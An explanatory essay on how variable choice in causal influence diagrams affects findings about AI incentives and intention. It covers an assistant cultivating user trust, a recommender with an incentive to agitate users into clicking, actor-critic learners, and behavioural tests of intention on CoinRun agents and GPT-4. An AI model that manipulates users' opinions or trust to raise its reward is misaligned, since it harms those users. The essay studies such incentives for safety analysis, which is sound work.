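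Total cholesterol includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it. One diet can raise the total by raising LDL and another by raising HDL, so the instruction "raise total cholesterol" has no single effect on that risk. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who used the example in 2004, called this an *ambiguous manipulation*. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error.

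Trust scores can be ambiguous in the same way. In the running example, each user could get one point for acting on the answer and one for lasting trust. A user who acted on the answer but has no lasting trust then scores 1, and her task succeeds with probability 0.8. A user who ignored the answer but has lasting trust also scores 1, but her task fails. Setting the trust score to 1 could therefore mean producing either kind of user.

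Because the score is ambiguous, a score of 1 predicts different success rates after explained and bare answers. Of every 28 users with that score after an explained answer, 27 acted on the answer, so about 77 per cent of the 28 succeed. After a bare answer, only 12 of every 18 users with that score acted on it, so about 53 per cent of the 18 succeed. A chain from the decision through the score to success is therefore wrong. A modeller who tested for an incentive on the score would get an expected utility of about 0.36 or 0.32, depending on which success rate he used.

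The merged node in drawing 2 does not have this fault, because each of its four values fixes both reliance and lasting trust. The fault returns when someone describes a result about that node as a result about "high trust". *Discovering Agents* points out that a causal model assumes a specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable. "High trust" has no such procedure until someone decides which part of trust to change.

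Redrawing the arrows may not help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers two correlated variables, total cholesterol and heart disease. It argues that, under a particular interpretation of intervening on them, no causal model with only these two variables correctly predicts the effects of the interventions.

### When a coarse model faithfully summarises a fine one

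Temperature summarises a gas well enough that we can predict how its pressure will respond to heating without tracking every molecule. Rubenstein and his co-authors set out to define what distinguishes summaries like temperature from ones like total cholesterol.

Their definition starts with a fine model, a coarse model and two translations. The first, τ, turns the values of the fine variables into values of the coarse ones, for example by adding LDL to HDL. The second, ω, matches each fine intervention under consideration with a coarse intervention. Write P_i for the probabilities in the fine model after intervention i, and Q_ω(i) for those in the coarse model after the matching intervention. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every such i,

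τ(P_i) = Q_ω(i).

Intervening on the molecules and then working out the temperature must give the same result as intervening on the temperature directly. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which develops a related notion without structural equations, describes the shared idea as a requirement that interventions and transformations commute.

Two further conditions apply. First, every coarse intervention must match at least one fine intervention, so that it corresponds to something that could be done. Second, if one fine intervention adds to another, its coarse counterpart must add to the other's coarse counterpart or be identical to it. Without this second condition, the coarse model could show an intervention on a system that nobody had touched.

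Total cholesterol fails the test because two fine-grained interventions that produce the same total lead to different rates of heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that an average can pass. When one group of variables affects another linearly, the first group's average can replace the whole group as a cause of the second group's average if every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second. For example, if three colleagues' trust in an assistant contributes equally to their team's results, "average trust" is a proper causal variable. If one colleague's trust matters five times as much as another's, the theorem doesn't apply, and raising the average by one point would have different effects depending on whose trust rose.

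Drawing 2 is an exact transformation of drawing 1 only for a restricted set of interventions. Setting both reliance and lasting trust in drawing 1 corresponds to setting the merged node in drawing 2 to one of its four values. Setting lasting trust alone has no counterpart, because reliance still varies between users and the merged node isn't fixed at any one value. Drawing 2 therefore counts as a faithful summary only if we exclude the intervention that showed lasting trust to be incidental. Rubenstein and his co-authors stress that their examples also depend on which interventions are allowed, and that a larger set would make the transformations inexact.

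Rubenstein and colleagues also prove two results about leaving variables out. A modeller can always drop variables that have no outgoing arrows, and in a graph without cycles he can drop any variable that nobody intends to intervene on. The first result lets him remove lasting trust from drawing 1, and the second lets him remove reliance, which gives drawing 4. They note that the second result holds only if the random inputs are allowed to depend on one another. Drawing 4 is therefore legitimate by their standard, though its dependent inputs make it faulty as a structural causal influence model. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), which studies how judgements of causation depend on the model, warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse.

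A graph with a cycle can also faithfully summarize a process if it describes the equilibrium the process reaches. Rubenstein and colleagues show this for a linear process that repeats the same steps with unchanging random inputs until it settles. A cycle could represent how trust and success sustain each other over many exchanges, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive applies only to graphs without cycles.

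#### Counterfactuals, decisions and information

An exact transformation preserves the probabilities that follow an intervention, but the definition of an incentive requires more than these probabilities because it relies on counterfactuals. Rubenstein and colleagues leave counterfactual reasoning for future work, and a small example shows that this gap matters.

Suppose an assistant chooses between two wordings of its advice on filing. Half the users file by date and half by name, whichever wording they read, and all print labels to match. Utility is 1 if the labels match the files, plus 0.1 if the assistant uses the second wording, which is shorter. In one model, the wording doesn't affect how anyone files. In the other, every user would have filed the opposite way if she had read the other wording. Both models predict the same results for every experiment that fixes the wording, the filing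 method or the labels, so each is an exact transformation of the other.

The optimal choice is the second wording. If each user is then given the labels she would have printed after the first wording, all the labels still match in the first model and utility stays at 1.1. In the second model, none match and utility drops to 0.1, so only that model has an incentive on the labels. Exact transformation therefore doesn't guarantee the same verdict, even when the variables are the same. This problem doesn't arise in the running example because its averages don't depend on how one sorts users into types.

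A modeller can treat each option as an intervention on the decision node. If the agent observes nothing before it chooses and the modeller leaves the decision and utility nodes unmerged, an exact transformation preserves every option's expected utility and therefore which options are optimal. This is why drawing 2 still predicted that the assistant would choose not to flatter.

The modeller must not merge a variable the agent observes with one it doesn't. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer a long or a short answer, and the assistant sees only her question, which gives no clue to her preference. It can match her preference half the time. If the modeller merges the question and the preference into "what the user wants" and keeps the information arrow, the assistant in the model observes the preference and matches it every time. The merge gives the agent knowledge it lacks and changes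 its optimal policy.

A redrawing has to get the effects of intervening on the chance nodes right, as well as the effects of the agent's choices. Preserving the probabilities under each policy is not enough. *Agent Incentives* gives an example of two diagrams that agree on all of these probabilities, but only one includes the arrow through which a variable really affects utility, and only that one shows the incentive on the variable.

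### Variables that one can set separately

The test for an incentive sets one variable on its own. This makes sense only if the variables in a model are *separately settable*, meaning that each can in principle take any of its values while the others are held fixed. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If one variable records whether she says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, no intervention could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". Her saying "hello" is part of her saying it loudly, not a cause of it.

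The rule prevents a modeller from settling the dispute between drawings 1 and 2 by putting all their nodes in one graph. The merged node T records whether the user has lasting trust, so nobody could remove her lasting trust while holding T at "acts on the answer, has lasting trust". A graph with both T and a separate node for lasting trust would have an arrow or a path between them, even though lasting trust is only part of what T records.

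In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) propose a way to include such variables in the same model. Their models contain constraints as well as ordinary causal equations, such as the rule that total cholesterol is the sum of its parts. An intervention on the total then has to specify which of the parts' equations to switch off. If only the equation for LDL is off, LDL accounts for the whole change. If all of them are off, the parts can take any values with the right sum, and the intervention is ambiguous. They note that such models can also include both a detailed model and its summary, with the translation between them as a constraint. Under this method, a modeller who intervenes on the trust score would have to state whether reliance or lasting trust changes to match it.

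The values of a single variable should also exclude one another. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. A single variable with the values "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" would leave out the cases in which both hit or neither does, and the model could no longer show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. Similarly, a variable with the values "trusts the assistant" and "checks for herself" would leave out users who do both.

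These rules narrow the choice of variables but don't settle it. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are still better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result by Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. He then asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between them.

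The difficulty can arise even when the variables can be set separately and no information is lost. Beckers and colleagues consider a point on a plane. One can change its horizontal position while keeping either its height or its angle from the origin fixed. The two operations move the point to different places, though both set its horizontal position to the same value.

The trust variables can be redrawn in the same way. We can replace reliance with a variable M, which records whether reliance and lasting trust (L) match, meaning that the user has both or neither. L and M together determine reliance, and every combination of their values is possible. Suppose a user acted on the answer, succeeded, and left with lasting trust. In drawing 1, removing her lasting trust leaves her reliance as it was, and the task still succeeds. With L and M as the variables, removing her lasting trust while holding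 M fixed means that she did not act on the answer either, so the task fails. Lasting trust now makes a difference to utility, although L's name and values are unchanged.

The order of events is a reason to prefer the original pair. By the time lasting trust forms, the user has already acted on the answer or ignored it. A favourable review she reads afterwards can change L without changing reliance, but nothing at that stage can change L without changing M.

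## Has the choice of variables changed the verdict in published analyses?

Researchers have had to choose between rival diagrams of real designs, and the choice affected their conclusions. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, examines two cases. One is a standard type of reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards. The other is a content recommender that Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, proposed with co-authors in 2021 as a safer design.

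### The actor-critic learner

In an *actor-critic* learner, the actor chooses an action, and the critic scores the available actions by predicting how much reward each will bring. Training adjusts the critic until its scores match the actual rewards, and adjusts the actor until it picks actions with high scores. The reward therefore shapes the actor's behaviour only through the critic.

Suppose the assistant in the running example learned this way. Its two actions are giving the explained answer and giving the bare one. The next *state* is whether the user acts on the answer, and the reward is 1 if her task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A well-trained critic scores the explained answer at 0.72 and the bare one at 0.32, so the actor gives the explained answer.

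Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with a challenge he made in a private communication in 2019. He questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system gives a strange result. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent. Its decision is the set of scores, and its utility is

−(reward − score of the chosen action)²,

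which is highest when the score is accurate. The actor's choice is not a decision in this diagram.

The critic's scores affect its utility through the predicted reward. They shape the actor's habits only during training, so within a single round they don't affect the state or the actual reward. Neither the state nor the actual reward is therefore on a path from the decision to utility, and the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on either. By the same reasoning, the assistant would have sought neither the user's reliance nor the success of her task. Kenton and colleagues call the diagram's conclusion incorrect because the system is trying to influence both the state and the actual reward "in an intuitive and practical sense".

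Adding an arrow from the scores to the action would not repair the diagram. It would create a path through the state and the reward, but the critic's utility depends on accuracy. A critic that could steer the actor would therefore favour whichever outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose bare answers succeeded only 5 per cent of the time and explained answers 72 per cent. The expected squared error would be 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the bare answer and 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20 for the explained one, so the critic would steer the actor towards the bare answer, which fails 95 per cent of the time.

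The diagram that Kenton and colleagues consider correct has two agents. The actor's decision is the action and its utility is the score of that action, while the critic keeps the decision and utility it had before. The actor affects the state and the reward, but neither affects the actor's utility. The critic's utility depends on the reward, which the critic's decision doesn't affect. A modeller who checked each agent separately would again find no incentive. Kenton and colleagues argue that the definition covers only one agent, so it doesn't apply here. They say a useful definition for several agents would have to capture the influence that actor and critic exert jointly, but they don't supply one.

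They also offer a coarser diagram, which leaves out the critic and treats the whole learner as one agent. In it, the action affects the state, the state affects the reward, and the reward is the utility. This diagram shows incentives on both the state and the reward, as they intuitively expected. For the assistant, the test on reliance gives the same result as in drawing 1.

The critic-only diagram is factually wrong because it does not show the actor as an agent. According to Kenton and colleagues, the other two diagrams are both accurate and differ only in detail. But the analysis finds incentives on the state and the reward in one and cannot begin in the other, so here the choice of variables decides whether there is a verdict.

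### What justifies the coarse diagram?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarse diagram, and provide one. They extend Rubenstein and colleagues' test for a faithful summary to agents that adapt, by considering interventions that change how the environment works, for example by changing the probability of each state after each action.

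The proof compares what the two versions of the learner would do after any such change. The critic's optimal score for each action is that action's expected reward, and the actor picks the action with the higher score, so it picks the same action as a single agent that maximises expected reward. Suppose the assistant's answers became so bad that tasks succeeded with probability 0.1 if the user acted on them and 0.5 if she did not. She acts on explained answers with probability 0.9 and on bare ones with probability 0.4, so the critic would score the explained answer at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 and the bare one at 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. Both the actor and the single agent would switch to bare answers.

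This argument assumes that the critic's scores have come to match the environment. If the critic kept overrating an action, the actor would keep choosing it, and the coarse diagram would predict the wrong behaviour.

Treating agents with the same goal as a single agent is not always accurate. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a utility of 1 if they both choose 0, a utility of 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The merged model leaves out that outcome. It becomes accurate if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

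Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels, and tried to predict how the results would shift when the citizens' preferences changed. When the median vote decided, treating each country as one agent reduced the error by about 89 per cent compared with predicting no shift at all. When a randomly selected citizen decided, treating each country as one agent increased the error by about 9 per cent. One can therefore test whether a group acts like a single agent.

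If the test succeeds, a modeller can use the coarse diagram, but the detailed one is still acceptable. Someone who wants to know what the whole learner will do to its users has good reason to use the coarse diagram, while an engineer who plans to replace the critic needs the detailed one. The proof explains why the learner as a whole acts as if it were pursuing reward, but it gives no basis for choosing between these questions.

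### The content recommender

The recommender in *Agent Incentives* chooses posts for a user. Its designers want it to suit her interests but don't want it to feed her polarising posts that make her clicks more predictable. If the reward is the number of clicks, a path runs from the posts through her influenced opinion to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence her opinion.

Everitt and his co-authors propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts may still change her opinion, but no arrow leads from the changed opinion to the reward. The recommender therefore has no incentive to change her opinion, but it still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks by choosing posts she would like.

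In this invented example, much depends on the predictor. A recommender can show a user a feed of either two balanced posts or two heated posts. She clicks on any balanced post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first heated post with probability 0.4, but reading it agitates her, and she then clicks on the second with probability 0.8. One predictor learns from users who saw each post by itself, and the other from users who read whole feeds.

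| Feed | Expected true clicks | Prediction from single posts | Prediction from whole feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heated | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.2 |

A recommender that maximises true clicks chooses the heated feed. If the user's opinion stayed as it would have been after a balanced post, the heated feed would bring only 0.8 clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to influence her opinion. With the single-post predictor as its reward, it chooses the balanced feed, but with the whole-feed predictor it chooses the heated one again.

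The causal influence diagram is the same for both predictors. This user's changed opinion does not affect the reward in either case, since the prediction would stay at 1.2 even if the heated post left her unmoved. The test for an instrumental control incentive on her opinion is therefore negative for both. But with the whole-feed predictor, the recommender picks heated posts because they tend to agitate people.

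Kenton and colleagues conclude that the published graph is ambiguous, and that under one plausible reading the recommender does influence the user in a goal-directed way. They add that the earlier analysis was probably based on the other reading, with a procedure that *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes in more detail. *Agent Incentives* had warned in its text that the predictor must not build in the effects of earlier posts, and had suggested training it on posts offered individually, but a reader who applied the path criterion to the diagram would have missed that warning.

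In this case, the diagram did not show where the predictor came from. None of the original variables were merged or split, unlike in the actor-critic case.

### Nodes for mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues record such facts by giving every variable a *mechanism node*, which stands for the rule that produces the variable from its causes. The mechanism of the user's opinion is how users respond to posts, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

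An intervention on an ordinary variable happens in one round, after training. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every round, so the agent can learn about it and adapt. If its policy changes as a result, its behaviour depends on how that part of the world works. Kenton and colleagues propose this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence.

In the recommender example, if heated posts stopped agitating people and the designers retrained the predictor, the whole-feed prediction for the heated feed would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and the recommender would switch to balanced posts. The enlarged diagram shows this dependence as a path from the mechanism of the user's opinion, through the mechanism of predicted clicks, to the policy. With the single-post predictor there is no such path, because retraining would not change its predictions.

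The full procedure builds a diagram from experiments.

1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other changes. Repeat for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. Where a policy responds to a variable's mechanism, cut off that variable's effects and check whether the policy still responds. If it does, and if the response stops once the decision itself has no effects, the agent values the variable for its own sake.
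3. Label the variables that an agent values for their own sake as utilities, and the variables whose mechanisms respond to them as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the mouse slipped three times out of four, it would do better to choose left, so its policy depends on how slippery the ice is. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would ignore how slippery the ice was. Its position is therefore a means to the end of getting the cheese.

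The same procedure identifies the error in the critic-only diagram. Changing how the actor's choices are scored changes its policy, so the actor's choice is a decision.

Kenton and colleagues say that an incentive analysis based on the ordinary graph can be trusted only if no mechanism, except those of decisions, has an incoming arrow. They think this assumption is often reasonable, because causal modellers commonly treat mechanisms as independent. But they also describe training a click predictor on past user data as common practice, and their example shows that such a predictor can violate the condition. Developers who train a reward on people's reactions to an assistant should therefore check the condition before trusting an analysis based on the ordinary graph.

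Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, and another is that no two agents share a utility. When a person and a robot helper have the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. If an assistant's goals matched its user's perfectly, the procedure would treat the two as one agent, and one could no longer ask whether the assistant had sought the user's trust.

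The procedure may also change which system counts as having sought influence. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a trained policy that no longer learns as an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects, but they do count the system that includes the training process. On this view, if an assistant with a fixed policy cultivates trust, the goal-directedness comes at least partly from its training.

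### Do the experiments choose the variables?

The procedure can settle some of the disputes about the assistant. For example, its first step includes the experiment needed for drawing 4 to rule out an arrow from lasting trust to success.

The procedure can't settle the dispute between drawings 1 and 2, because its experiments confirm both. In drawing 1, reliance and lasting trust are separate. If explained answers began to produce less reliance than bare ones, the assistant would switch to bare answers, so its policy responds to the mechanism of reliance. Changing how lasting trust forms wouldn't affect the policy, because the utility depends only on task success. In drawing 2, reliance and lasting trust are combined in one node, "trust", whose mechanism includes the way reliance forms. Some changes to that mechanism therefore alter the policy, which is enough for the procedure to draw an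 arrow.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms work out the structure among given variables but do not choose the variables. They advise modellers to include variables that represent what the modellers care about, either because an agent might use them as means or because they matter in themselves. They describe the level of detail as particularly important and warn that it may affect whether the procedure finds an agent. They leave a general treatment of dropping variables to future work.

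Kenton and colleagues also show that a variable's label depends on which other variables are in the model. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change of temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If correctness is left out instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. The researchers find none of these descriptions unreasonable.

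In the version of the running example with a later reward, the label for lasting trust could change in the same way. The procedure labels trust as a means to the reward if the diagram includes the user's later conversations, but as something the assistant values for its own sake if the diagram stops at the end of the first conversation. Both diagrams imply that the assistant sought the trust, but only the first shows that it would stop seeking trust if the later reward ended.

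Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if none of the parts behind a coarse variable adapts to changes elsewhere, the coarse variable can't behave like an agent in any non-trivial way, as long as the summary keeps every distinction among that variable's direct causes. This rules out some spurious agents, but it has no bearing on how to divide a user's trust into variables.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether something is an agent depends on the choice of boundary, causal variables, and criteria for a meaningful goal and for adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary, though their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof. They leave open how to choose among such frames, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard. Predictive power alone would not decide between drawings 1 and 2, since both predict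 the same choices by the assistant.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself" and proposes to ground agency in how a system processes information. The objection identifies a drawback of frame-dependence but doesn't show that the view is false. Even if information processing settled which systems are agents, two modellers could agree that the assistant is an agent and still disagree about whether its user's reliance and lasting trust belong in the same variable.

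## Do formal definitions of intention avoid the problem?

An incentive is a feature of a modelled situation, while an intention belongs to an agent, so a definition of intention might seem to depend less on which variables the modeller chooses. Researchers have defined intention in the same causal framework, so we can test their definitions on the same diagrams.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome.

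The formal definition compares the agent's act with a *reference set* of alternatives. Suppose the agent takes an alternative, but certain variables still get the values that the original act would have given them. If some alternative is now at least as good as the original act, the effect on those variables was reason enough for the act. The agent *intends to affect* a variable if it belongs to a set that passes this test and has no smaller subset that passes. This last requirement, called *subset-minimality*, keeps irrelevant variables out.

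In the running example, the act is the explained answer, with expected utility 0.72, and the alternative is the bare answer, with 0.32. In drawing 1, where reliance, task success and lasting trust are separate variables, we let the assistant give the bare answer but fix one variable at its value under the explained answer. With reliance fixed, expected utility rises to 0.72, so the bare answer is just as good and the assistant intends to affect reliance. Fixing task success gives the same result. With lasting trust fixed, expected utility stays at 0.32. Lasting trust could count as intended only as part of a larger set, such as reliance and lasting trust together, but minimality excludes that set because fixing reliance alone is enough.

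The test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the agent's act but gives a variable the value it would have had under the alternative. The definition of intention does the reverse, which corrects two faults in the incentive test described in earlier sections.

- The lecturer who puts her lecture online for a 20-point replay bonus has an incentive on attendance, although she regrets the empty seats. If she taught in person to the same half-empty room, the score would be 62, well below the 82 she gets online, so she doesn't intend the empty seats.
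- When an explained answer helps both by its reasoning and by the source it cites, and either would be enough, the incentive test finds nothing on either route alone. The intention test finds both, because fixing either one makes the bare answer succeed.

### The trolley and the loop

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition to a well-known pair of cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The agent prefers fewer deaths. He would have no reason to pull the lever if the five were safe anyway, so he intends to save them. He would still pull it if the one man were going to die anyway, so he doesn't intend that man's death.

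In the second case, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Suppose the model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits him, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. If the trolley were going to hit him whether or not the agent pulled the lever, one person would die either way, so leaving the lever alone would be just as good. The agent therefore intends the hit. If instead only the man's death were certain, the trolley wouldn't stop if the agent left the lever alone, and six people would die. The agent therefore doesn't intend the death.

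If we remove the variable for the hit and let the death itself stop the trolley, fixing the death saves the five, and the definition implies that the agent intended to kill the man. The track, the trolley and the agent's preferences have not changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and write that intention is "very much model dependent". They think the coarser model suits an agent who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

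### Adding a variable can reverse the verdict

Like merging variables in the loop case, adding a variable can change what an agent intends, even if the new variable only splits an existing arrow in two.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with the example of a student who studies for an exam. Studying costs her 1 unit of utility and brings good grades, which are worth 10 and also get her a job worth another 10, for a total of 19. If the grades were fixed, she would get the job too and have 20 without studying, so fixing the grades is enough to remove her reason to study. Fixing only the job is not enough, because she would have just 10 without studying. A set that contains both the grades and the job is not minimal, since the grades alone are enough. By the definition, then, she intends the grades but not the job.

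The remedy in the 2018 paper is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and to attach the first 10 units to it. Fixing the feeling and the job together gives 20, while fixing either alone gives 10. The pair is therefore minimal, so she now does intend to get the job.

The same reversal can happen with trust. In the version of the running example where the developer adds a reward of 0.5 for lasting trust, the explained answer is worth 1.04 and the bare one 0.49. The expected utilities below are for a bare answer with the named variables fixed at the values they have under the explained answer.

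| Variables fixed | Task success has its own node | No node for task success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Lasting trust | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Task success | 0.89 | – |
| Task success and lasting trust | 1.04 | – |
| Does the assistant intend to affect lasting trust? | Yes | No |

If the diagram has a node for task success, success and lasting trust form a minimal set, so the assistant correctly counts as intending to affect lasting trust. Without that node, only reliance can match 1.04, and it does so by itself, so lasting trust no longer counts as intended. Yet leaving the node out is harmless by the standards used for drawing 4, since the random inputs remain independent. Under the incentive test, there is an incentive on lasting trust with or without the node. In this case, the definition of intention is more sensitive to the choice of variables than the incentive test it might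 have replaced.

### Reference sets and costs

The modeller also chooses the reference set, which contains the alternatives an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job, because he would have earned the money anyway. They suggest comparing the action with a default action, or with what society regards as the moral choice, but expect disagreement about the right model.

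Their separate measure of blame also requires someone to choose which variables count as costs, which they write "depends in part on the modeler". The measure starts with how much more likely the act made an outcome than an alternative would have, and reduces this figure if the alternative had a higher cost. Suppose someone blames the assistant for the user's lasting trust. The explained answer raised its probability by 0.30 compared with the bare one. If the modeller ignores costs, the degree of blame is 0.30. If he counts the loss of 0.40 in task success as a cost of the bare answer, and gives cost a weight that their formula permits, the degree of blame falls to 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.18.

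### Intending an outcome in particular circumstances

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They object to how the 2018 paper moves from intending to affect a variable to intending a particular value of it. The 2018 paper requires that value to be the best one the agent considers possible. In their example, a recommender earns reward when a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which brings the highest reward whatever the recommender showed. The 2018 definition then implies that the recommender intends her to watch when she is asleep, the one case it cannot influence, but not when she is awake.

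Ward and colleagues therefore attach intention to outcomes in particular *settings*, where a setting is one complete assignment of the random inputs. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative from the reference set, and Y a set of variables. In chosen settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π. The agent intends those outcomes if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U(Y_π)],

and if neither Y nor any of the chosen sets of settings could be smaller. In words, once the outcomes are guaranteed, another policy would be at least as good.

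Their example of Alice's donation shows why the definition needs sets. She gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7 overall. She would still donate if she could get one of the benefits without donating, because that would be worth only 4, but not if she could get two, which would be worth 8. Every pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, so she intends all three benefits. The mailing list adds nothing to any set, so she doesn't intend to join it.

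The paper's arson case works the same way. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that their definition has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so merging or omitting variables affects what a graph allows in the same way for both. The exam problem also remains. Under their definition, the student intends to get the job if the modeller draws separate utility nodes for grades and the job, but not if her utility is a single node.

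### Minimality cannot divide a variable

Subset-minimality removes side effects by removing variables from a set. It has no way to remove part of a variable.

Suppose Bob's case also has a node for the garage, which is worth £6,000 to him, and the insurer pays £10,000 if it burns. Starting the fire gains him £4,000. He would gain the same amount if the garage burned without his help, so he intends it to burn. He would gain nothing if only the car burned, so he doesn't intend the car to burn. But if a modeller uses one variable, "fire damage", for both the garage and the car, Bob intends the fire damage, because he would still be £4,000 better off if it occurred without his help. That variable is the only member of the set, so minimality can't remove the car.

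Drawing 3 of the running example has the same weakness. It merges task success and lasting trust into one node, "a satisfied, loyal user". Fixing that node while the assistant gives the bare answer brings expected utility to 0.72, so the node counts as intended.

The reference to settings helps a little. Of every 100 users, 30 gain lasting trust because the assistant explained its answer. The task also succeeds for 24 of them and fails for the other six. Guaranteeing the outcome for those six adds nothing to utility, so minimality excludes them, and the assistant didn't intend their trust. But under the definition, it did intend the other 24 to be "satisfied and loyal". There are also 12 users for whom the explanation makes the task succeed but who would never form lasting trust. By the same reasoning, the assistant intended them to be "satisfied and not loyal". It would be odd to say that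 the assistant wanted loyalty from some users and its absence from others when loyalty doesn't affect its utility. Applied to drawing 1, the definition implies that the assistant intended none of the 30 gains.

### Are the agent's own variables the right ones?

Both definitions address this by making intention depend on how the agent sees the world. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner evaluate intention relative to the agent's probabilities and utilities. Ward and colleagues call their definition *subjective intention* and interpret the model as a record of the agent's beliefs. Both papers discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

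This answer rules out some bad models. Bob knows that a garage can burn without the car next to it burning, and a variable with only the values "fire damage" and "no fire damage" cannot express that belief. But a merged variable with four values, one for each combination of burnt or unburnt garage and car, leaves out nothing Bob believes. To reject that model, we would have to claim that he represents the garage and the car separately, which is a claim about how his mind organises his beliefs as well as about their content.

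The answer also has the uncomfortable consequence that two assistants can behave identically but differ in what they intend. Suppose they have the same utility and information and make the same choices in every situation, but one represents reliance and lasting trust as separate variables, while the other uses a single variable with a value for each combination of the two. The second would intend its users' lasting trust and the first would not, although both would pass up flattery that increased trust but reduced task success. This difference in intention would not help anyone predict their behaviour.

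### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*, which needs no information about utility. An observer guarantees a set of outcomes and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the set is minimal, the agent intended those outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative.

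Ward and colleagues first apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of a level. Other researchers had found that an agent trained with the coin always there ran to the end even when they put the coin directly in front of the agent. By the behavioural definition, it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin moved. During the first agent's training, reaching the end and getting the coin happened together, so a single variable for "finishing the level" would have fitted everything it did. The researchers exposed the difference between the two goals by moving the coin, which they could do only because they treated its position as a separate variable. Ward and colleagues add that checking every minimal set would be infeasible in practice.

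Their demonstrations with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, published in 2024, follow the same plan. They gave the model a scenario, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and judged whether the meaning of the reply changed.

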